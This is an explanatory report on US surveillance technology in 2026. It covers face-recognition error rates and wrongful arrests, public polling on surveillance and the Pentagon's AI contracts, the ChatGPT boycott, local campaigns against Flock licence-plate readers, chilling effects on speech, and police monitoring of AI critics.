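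The share of alarms that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the proportion of people who are targets, s is the proportion of targets the program catches, and f is the proportion of other people it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, even a very small f can produce far more false alarms than true ones. The table shows how the same program would perform in three searches with made-up numbers of targets.

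| Search | People searched | Targets | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the whole population | 330 million | 3,000 | 2,970 | 330,000 | 0.9% |
| Attackers among people with a link to an earlier lead | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| Everyone who attended a protest | 330 million | 3.3 million | 3.27 million | 327,000 | 91% |

In the second search, investigators start with people they have some reason to suspect. One in 100 of these people is a target, compared with one in 110,000 in the first search, so the same program becomes useful. This fits the evidence on past programs, in which targeted collection produced far better results than bulk collection of phone records.

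The third search is more worrying because its targets are not rare. In a search for terrorists, false alarms far outnumber correct matches because there are so few terrorists to find, but many people attend protests, belong to a religion or support a party. Software that is nearly useless for finding attackers could therefore be quite good at listing a government's critics. This makes inaccuracy a weaker protection against political surveillance than the standard terrorism example suggests.

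Human review makes the results more accurate but takes time. The experts in Chen and colleagues' experiment spent 18 minutes on each profile. At that rate, checking the 333,000 people flagged in the first search would take about 100,000 hours, or a year's work for 50 people, which a large agency could manage. If the reviewers cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and kept 90 percent of the targets, about 2,700 targets and 3,300 innocent people would remain, so more than half of those still under suspicion would be innocent.

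Reviewers who read only the software's summary cannot tell what it got wrong. A second program has a similar problem if it uses the same data, because the same out-of-date address may mislead both. Review helps most when the reviewer has independent evidence, such as the original record or an alibi.

Software can also avoid false alarms by reporting only the matches it rates as very likely to be correct. Lermen and colleagues calculated that 90 percent of the matches reported by one version of their system could be correct even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, though the system would find just 9 percent of the matches that existed. To reach that accuracy, it would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million accounts that have no match. But the researchers tested it on only about 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure a rate that low.

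London's live face recognition produced ten false alerts from more than three million faces, which shows that a search of a very large crowd can produce few false alarms. The system only matches faces against a watchlist, and an officer can check a match by asking for identification. It is much harder to determine whether someone is planning an attack, and an innocent person may have no way to prove that they aren't.

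### How accurate face recognition is

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs the most widely used accuracy tests for face recognition. When software searches a photo collection, the tests count *misses*, where it fails to find someone who is in the collection, and *false alarms*, where it matches someone who isn't in the collection to somebody who is.

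The best face recognition software rarely misses a match when the photograph is good. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for software from the Japanese company NEC. Competitors have continued to improve, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its own software came first in most of NIST's latest search tests in August.

Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, added his 2004 portrait to a collection of photographs of 12 million other people and searched it using other photographs of himself (Grother 2026, in *Face Recognition*). Recent software ranked his portrait first even when he searched with a picture taken in full profile. He said a search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the collection, the photographs aren't too many years apart, and the image is unaltered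 and reasonably clear.

Police often can't meet those conditions. The suspect may not be in the collection, and a security camera may have caught only a small, blurred face. Grother showed that very low-resolution images can make the software confuse different people, so a bad photograph can cause a false match as well as a missed one. The software also still has trouble with identical twins.

Facial recognition results also depend on the software's settings. An automatic gate at an airport reports a match only if the similarity score is above a set threshold. In a criminal investigation, police may use no threshold and instead get a ranked list of the most similar faces for a person to review. The software then returns candidates even if the person they're looking for isn't in the collection. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that a similarity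 score can't be read as the probability of a match.

An error rate that is fine for unlocking a phone can be far too high for identifying a stranger, because searching a larger collection creates more chances for a false match. Apple says that a random person has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID. The collection behind ICE's Mobile Fortify app reportedly holds 200 million images. If a police search of that many images had the same error rate for each comparison, it would produce about 200 false matches. This is only a rough estimate, because some search software doesn't make separate comparisons and an agency can set a stricter threshold for a match.

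### Differences between groups

False alarms are more common for some groups than for others. With one program in NIST's search test, they were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. With another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. The collection contained about three times as many East Asian as East European women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them, but this can explain only a small part of the 200-fold gap. NIST cautions that these rates don't apply to other collections.

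The problem also appears when software compares just two photographs. For one program, Grother reports that the chance of falsely matching two different men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 for men born in Eastern Europe to about 1 in 1,550 for men born in West Africa.

Misses and false alarms have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, and bad lighting can make them more common for people with dark skin. False alarms vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, so better cameras alone won't fix them. The cause may be that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups.

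Large gaps in false-alarm rates aren't inevitable. In its 2019 study, NIST found that the programs with the most equal false-alarm rates in searches were also among the most accurate. An agency's choice of software can therefore greatly affect the people it searches for.

### Wrongful arrests

As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12. Both are minimum figures, since people may never learn that software led the police to them.

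One of those arrested was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The software made the first mistake, but anyone who compared the footage with Woodruff could have caught it. Her case shows that human reviewers may not correct the software's mistakes.

A false match can also do harm without an arrest. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted or banned customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of bad matches. The Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches and barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

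The nine or 12 known wrongful arrests over several years could mean that such arrests are extremely rare or that they are rarely discovered. Nobody can say which without knowing how many searches police ran, how many produced a wrong match and how many of those matches officers acted on.

### What agencies haven't measured

NIST tests software on photographs whose correct matches it knows, and university researchers test language models on volunteers, public accounts or invented interviews. These tests don't show what happens when officers use the tools on the public, and US agencies have published very little about that.

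The most useful figures on Mobile Fortify would be how many people officers scanned, how often the app returned the wrong person, and what the officers did next, broken down by group. The department could report how often people lived at the addresses ICE's ELITE app gave for them, and whether addresses with high confidence scores were right more often than those with low ones. Reviewers could check the language model that summarizes tips to ICE by comparing a random sample of summaries with the original tips and counting the invented or missing details.

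Figures are missing on how many Americans' records intelligence agencies have analyzed with AI, how many people the software flagged, and how many of those people turned out to be of no interest. Targets the software missed are harder to count because nobody knows about them, but testing it on solved cases would give an estimate.

Agencies should also record how often reviewers overrule the software. A low rate could mean that the software is usually right or that reviewers approve whatever it suggests. Supervisors could find out which by slipping known false matches into the reviewers' work. If reviewers approved most of them, more accurate software would still reduce mistakes, but human review would do little to protect the people it wrongly matched.

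## Does public pressure change what companies and governments do?

In 2026, protest against surveillance had its clearest effect on local governments, dozens of which stopped using Flock's number-plate readers. It had less effect on the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies. OpenAI tightened the wording of its contract within days of a public outcry but kept the contract and its lawful-use clause.

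### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans object to bulk surveillance when asked about it directly. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 citizens, 59 percent called collecting and analyzing Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion. Only 20 percent thought it was justified to fight terrorism and crime. Democrats were more opposed than Republicans, but 49 percent of Republicans also called it an intrusion.

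The same people were almost evenly split when YouGov asked whether they would sacrifice more privacy "if it resulted in less crime and terrorism", with about 34 percent saying they would and 38 percent saying they wouldn't. They had to assume that surveillance works to answer that question, but not to answer the other one.

In YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025), 42 percent of respondents would have traded privacy for safety and 33 percent wouldn't. Opposition has grown since then, and much of the growth seems to come from Democrats. The share of Democrats who thought the government went too far in collecting data to prevent terrorism rose from 47 to 59 percent in a year, while the Republican share stayed at 32 percent. These figures are rough, because each group contained only a few hundred people and YouGov changed the question slightly, but they suggest that people's views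 on surveillance depend partly on who is running the government.

People are far more willing to accept surveillance of suspects. In the 2026 survey, 60 percent said the government could monitor a citizen's GPS location only while investigating that person for a crime. Another 22 percent said it never could, and 6 percent said it always could.

### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline, for *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, commissioned the poll. In March, Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), from Demand Progress, a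 group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, covered 1,251 likely voters.

| Poll and question | Favors the company or limits | Favors the military or access | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult: may AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance? | 53% | 29% | 43% say they may |
| Morning Consult: is penalizing Anthropic overreach or necessary? (people aware of the dispute) | 50% | 35% | 39% overreach, 44% necessary |
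| Change Research: Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% | 14% Anthropic, 62% Hegseth |
| Demand Progress: should the government be able to force unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% say no | Not given | Not given |
| Demand Progress: the same, for analyzing citizens' personal data? | 66% say no | Not given | 52% say no |

The question that named Hegseth divided the parties most sharply. Democrats chose Anthropic by 78 percent to 4, while Republicans chose Hegseth by more than four to one. Despite this split, Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines". A majority of Republicans did oppose forced access when the question was about citizens' personal data, so many of them apparently dislike this kind of surveillance but don't want to side with Anthropic against the defense secretary.

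Broad statements got the most agreement. In the Morning Consult poll, 70 percent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, a question the courts haven't settled. Only 46 percent said the government should be able to use AI surveillance solely on specific targets with a warrant. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 76 percent of 2,200 adults were concerned that AI could enable "unprecedented government surveillance". People can be concerned without supporting a particular law, and the sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards.

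Morning Consult found that only 12 percent of respondents had heard a lot about the dispute, while 56 percent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all," so many were forming an opinion as they answered.

Congress also doesn't always act when public opinion is lopsided. Only 12 percent of voters in the Demand Progress poll wanted Congress to renew Section 702 without reforms. Yet the surveillance has continued since the law lapsed in June, and Congress hasn't passed the limits on buying data that 37 percent of voters wanted attached to any renewal.

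### Polls on police cameras

Opinion has turned against license plate readers. A YouGov survey of 20,000 people found 46 percent opposed to Flock's cameras in their communities and 38 percent in favor, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. A year earlier, most respondents had supported them.

In the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a survey of 1,435 adults, 54 percent opposed police use of the cameras in their community and 35 percent supported it. Opinion depended on the purpose, with about 88 percent accepting use of the cameras to find missing or abducted children but only 18 percent accepting it to monitor protests. When the institute showed people accurate but one-sided messages, their policy preferences shifted by less than five percentage points in either direction.

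Some people who opposed license plate cameras still didn't want existing ones removed. According to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*, when the institute asked about existing programs, 45 percent wanted police to keep them with new restrictions, 16 percent wanted no change and about a third wanted to end them. The respondents had volunteered for online surveys, so the sample wasn't random.

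A survey by Hanwha Vision, which sells cameras, got a more favorable result by offering a middle option. *Public aid or public worry?*, from 98.3 FM The Word, reports that 35 percent chose "yes, but only with strict rules", which produced a majority when added to the unconditional supporters. CivicScience (2026) found that among people with an opinion, 52 percent wanted police to enter a case number for every search, while 43 percent supported canceling contracts over privacy concerns. A city council could therefore cite polls for either removing its cameras or regulating them, but it would have much more trouble finding public support for using them on protesters.

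### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, began in early February 2026, before OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. Its organizers objected to ICE's use of OpenAI's technology and to donations that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife made to a pro-Trump group. The agreement brought the campaign far more attention, and supporters protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March.

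By then organizers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Their total included people who had shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website, so it doesn't show how many canceled a subscription.

Outside estimates confirm that an unusual number of people removed ChatGPT. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, uses data from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. US uninstallations rose 295 percent from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February, and one-star reviews rose 775 percent the same day. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstallations averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days.

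Those percentages don't show how many people left, because Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of uninstalls. Its figures for active users suggest a much smaller effect. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 percent that Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but the total was only 2 percent below the previous week's. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 percent on Monday.

Claude gained from the dispute, though its rise in the app charts had begun earlier. It ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January and was about 20 places from the top by 22 February, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl. It reached first place on 28 February, and on 2 March more Americans downloaded it than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

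It is unclear whether the effect lasted, because Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March. A further decline that month wouldn't by itself show that the boycott worked, since ChatGPT was already losing market share. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's share of daily US users among the seven largest chatbot apps fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, with most of the loss going to Google's Gemini. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing monthly cancellations and the number of people who returned. Some users may have switched to Gemini over the Pentagon agreement, but Google also accepted a lawful-use clause in April.

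The boycott probably helped change OpenAI's terms. On 2 March, while uninstallations were still high, OpenAI added the limits on domestic surveillance and purchased data, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". But lawyers were criticizing the contract's wording and employees were protesting at the same time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lost users mattered. The limit on purchased data was a substantive change, but OpenAI remained a Pentagon supplier.

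### Employee protest, then and now

Google and OpenAI accepted lawful-use clauses despite opposition from employees, who might be expected to have more influence than customers because AI companies depend on a small number of specialists. An open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided* asked the leaders of both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. By 27 February, more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed, and hundreds more signed later.

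Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March. She said surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got. Her resignation drew attention to how quickly OpenAI had made the agreement, but it came after the company had revised its wording.

Google's employees had much more success in 2018 with their protest against Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

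The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and 14 months later it accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use terms. The protest changed the supplier and kept Google out of one kind of work for several years, but it didn't end the program. Google could drop its public pledges because no contract or law required it to keep them.

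Employees may have less influence now. Maven was a small contract for Google, while military AI has become a large market that all the leading companies want to enter. Google also fired about 50 workers in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, which gave others a reason to keep quiet. In 2026, companies had just seen the Pentagon threaten to exclude a supplier that refused its terms. A larger protest might still have succeeded, as only a small fraction of Google's workforce signed the 2026 letter and few people resigned.

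### The campaigns against Flock

Opponents of Flock's number-plate readers have mostly worked through local government, but some use less formal methods, such as destroying cameras. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a man named O'Rourke, who says "I don't want to pay to be surveilled" and holds a sign fixed to a roof rake in front of a camera near his home.

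Counts of the contracts Flock has lost vary widely. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, told reporters that 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). EFF counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, canceled or rejected Flock programs in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) reports cancellations by about 23 city councils since the start of 2026, far fewer than the 165 Secure Justice had recorded for the year by late August.

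Some of the difference comes from definitions and dates. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes counties, sheriffs and other institutions as well as city councils, and it counts suspensions along with canceled and expired contracts. It dates each entry by the vote or news report, so a camera may still have been running when the tracker recorded its removal. A tally compiled before August would also have missed the busiest month.

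These trackers don't count renewals, so it is hard to say what share of Flock's customers are leaving. Flock told reporters that it had added about ten new cities for every non-renewal in 2026, and that more than 5,000 communities use its products. With Secure Justice's count of 165 cancellations, that ratio would mean about 1,650 new cities in eight months, or a third of Flock's total, so Flock probably defines non-renewals more narrowly. Either way, 214 departures over more than five years equal about 4 percent of its current customers. Flock could show how many customers are leaving by publishing how many contracts came up for renewal each month and how many customers renewed.

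The opposition comes from both parties. In August two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their Flock contracts on the same day (Gioino, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, 2026). Republican governors in Texas and Florida imposed restrictions within days of each other. Flock also became an issue in the midterm elections, according to PBS, though policing groups restated their strong support for the company. In November the San Diego council voted unanimously to turn off its Flock readers and smart-streetlight cameras (KOGO News, *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras*, 2026). Several council members had changed their positions amid concerns about privacy and police abuse (Hindmon and Rusch, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, 2026).

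Evidence of misuse seems to have persuaded officials more than general arguments for privacy. Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February to cancel its Flock cameras after discovering unauthorized access to its data, while Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras (Lee, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, 2026). The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that a grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony charges for misusing Flock data. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

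Local campaigners also have advantages that opponents of the Pentagon's contracts lack. They can often obtain the search logs, question a council at an open meeting, and organize around the date when a contract needs renewing, while residents have no comparable vote on a classified contract. EFF credits much of its side's success in 2025 to officials who began treating surveillance purchases as political decisions instead of routine police business.

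### What replaced the cameras

Ending a contract with Flock doesn't always end the surveillance. Denver was among EFF's 23 successes in 2025, but in March 2026 it gave a contract for number-plate readers to Axon, another police supplier, according to Breached.company (2026). *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that other cities have also switched and that privacy experts consider the replacements no better.

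Los Angeles police announced in July that they wouldn't renew with Flock because its terms gave the company ownership of the data, but they were still negotiating in September. The city's police commission now requires public input and a commission vote before police sign any new contract for plate readers, a change that could matter more than the choice of company.

The two state restrictions differ in scope. Florida's transportation department barred plate readers from state highways, regardless of manufacturer. The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, which on its face leaves them free to buy from a competitor.

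Flock has changed its own terms too. Its chief executive said it would cut the default storage period from 30 days to seven, and the company now prohibits customers from using its services to stalk or harass people. The shorter period limits police searches, because police can't search for a trip that the system has already deleted. The ban on stalking adds less, since stalking was already a crime.

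Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, dropped a planned connection with Flock in February 2026, after a Super Bowl advertisement for a different Ring feature alarmed viewers. Ring said the project would take more time and resources than it had expected. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, notes that Flock had nothing to do with the advertisement. Public anger is still the most likely explanation for the timing.

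The best measure of these campaigns would be a separate count of the places that stopped using plate readers, those that changed suppliers, and those that kept the cameras under stricter rules. A list of canceled Flock contracts combines the first two groups and omits the third. Keeping the cameras under stricter rules was the most common preference in the National Policing Institute's survey.

### Does surveillance deter lawful speech and reading?

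Public pressure depends on people being willing to criticize the government and to read about what it does. Some people say surveillance makes them more careful. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 25 percent of respondents said they had at some point decided against posting or sending something because the government might be monitoring it. The figure was 24 percent in 2025, so it barely changed during a year of publicity about government surveillance. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 12 percent said concerns about number-plate readers had affected where they drove or whether they went somewhere in the past year.

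The surveys rely on people's own accounts of their behavior, which may be wrong. People who dislike surveillance may exaggerate its effect on them, and people who have grown used to being cautious may not notice that they are. The surveys also can't distinguish a person who decided not to join a protest from one who decided not to post a threat.

*Chilling Effects*, by Jonathon Penney (2016), found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, fell by about 20 percent after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. It found that after the disclosures, people searched less for terms that study participants had rated as likely to get them in trouble with the US government.

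Reading about terrorism is legal, and most of the people who stopped were presumably students, journalists or curious readers. But Snowden's disclosures reached everyone at once, so researchers had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the surveillance. Both studies partly made up for this by comparing sensitive topics with less sensitive ones, but interest in terrorism might have declined for other reasons, and neither study can show what any individual would otherwise have read.

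An experiment avoids that problem. In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then asked whether they would comment on a post about US airstrikes. The reminder made participants less willing to speak if they considered the monitoring justified and thought they held a minority view. The experiment is less realistic, though, because participants only reported what they would do, about one invented post.

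All three studies predate language models that can read everyone's posts. The effect could be larger now if people believe a machine reads everything, or smaller if they have stopped expecting privacy. A city that is removing its plate readers could help test this by switching them off in randomly chosen districts first and counting visitors to clinics, places of worship and political meetings, without recording who they are. If attendance rose where the readers were off, that would be much better evidence than another survey, provided residents knew which readers were working.

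### When the critics are critics of AI

Police have also monitored people who object to AI itself. In December 2025, a Philadelphia fusion center, an office where local, state and federal police share intelligence, sent a bulletin about AI data centers to similar offices across the country. According to *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026), the bulletin warned that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centers and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk.

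The bulletin acknowledged that there was no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the Philadelphia area. Its evidence included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to an anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. Police have good reason to investigate a threat of arson, but much less reason to treat lawful protest, even if disruptive, as a sign of terrorism, since doing so can put everyone at a planning meeting under suspicion. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil-rights lawyer, objected that opponents of data centers were raising "legitimate, popular political concerns".

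In 2010, Pennsylvania Governor Ed Rendell apologized after it became public that the state's homeland-security office had hired a private firm whose reports covered activists opposed to gas drilling. The Philadelphia bulletin from 15 years later suggests that the apology didn't stop police intelligence offices in the state from treating protest as a warning sign.

AI companies and federal law enforcement may soon exchange more information about US citizens. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) reports that industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, which would make these exchanges easier. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics.

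That claim is hard to assess without knowing who the sources are, and supporters of the designation give a different reason for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the March poll on AI surveillance, argued in an August report that the government should protect AI as a sector of its own because other critical industries now depend on it. This argument became more plausible in the fall, when hurried fixes for security flaws found by AI reportedly caused outages at banks and airlines. The group is also harder to dismiss as a lobby for surveillance because its president, Brad Carson, had joined former defense and intelligence officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

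Both sides could be right about the designation, because companies could use the same channel to report both hacking attempts and protesters. The government could limit what companies may share to technical evidence of attacks and specific threats of violence, and prohibit reports based on lawful criticism. If the companies and the FBI accepted those limits, there would be much less reason to fear that the designation is meant for dissenters.
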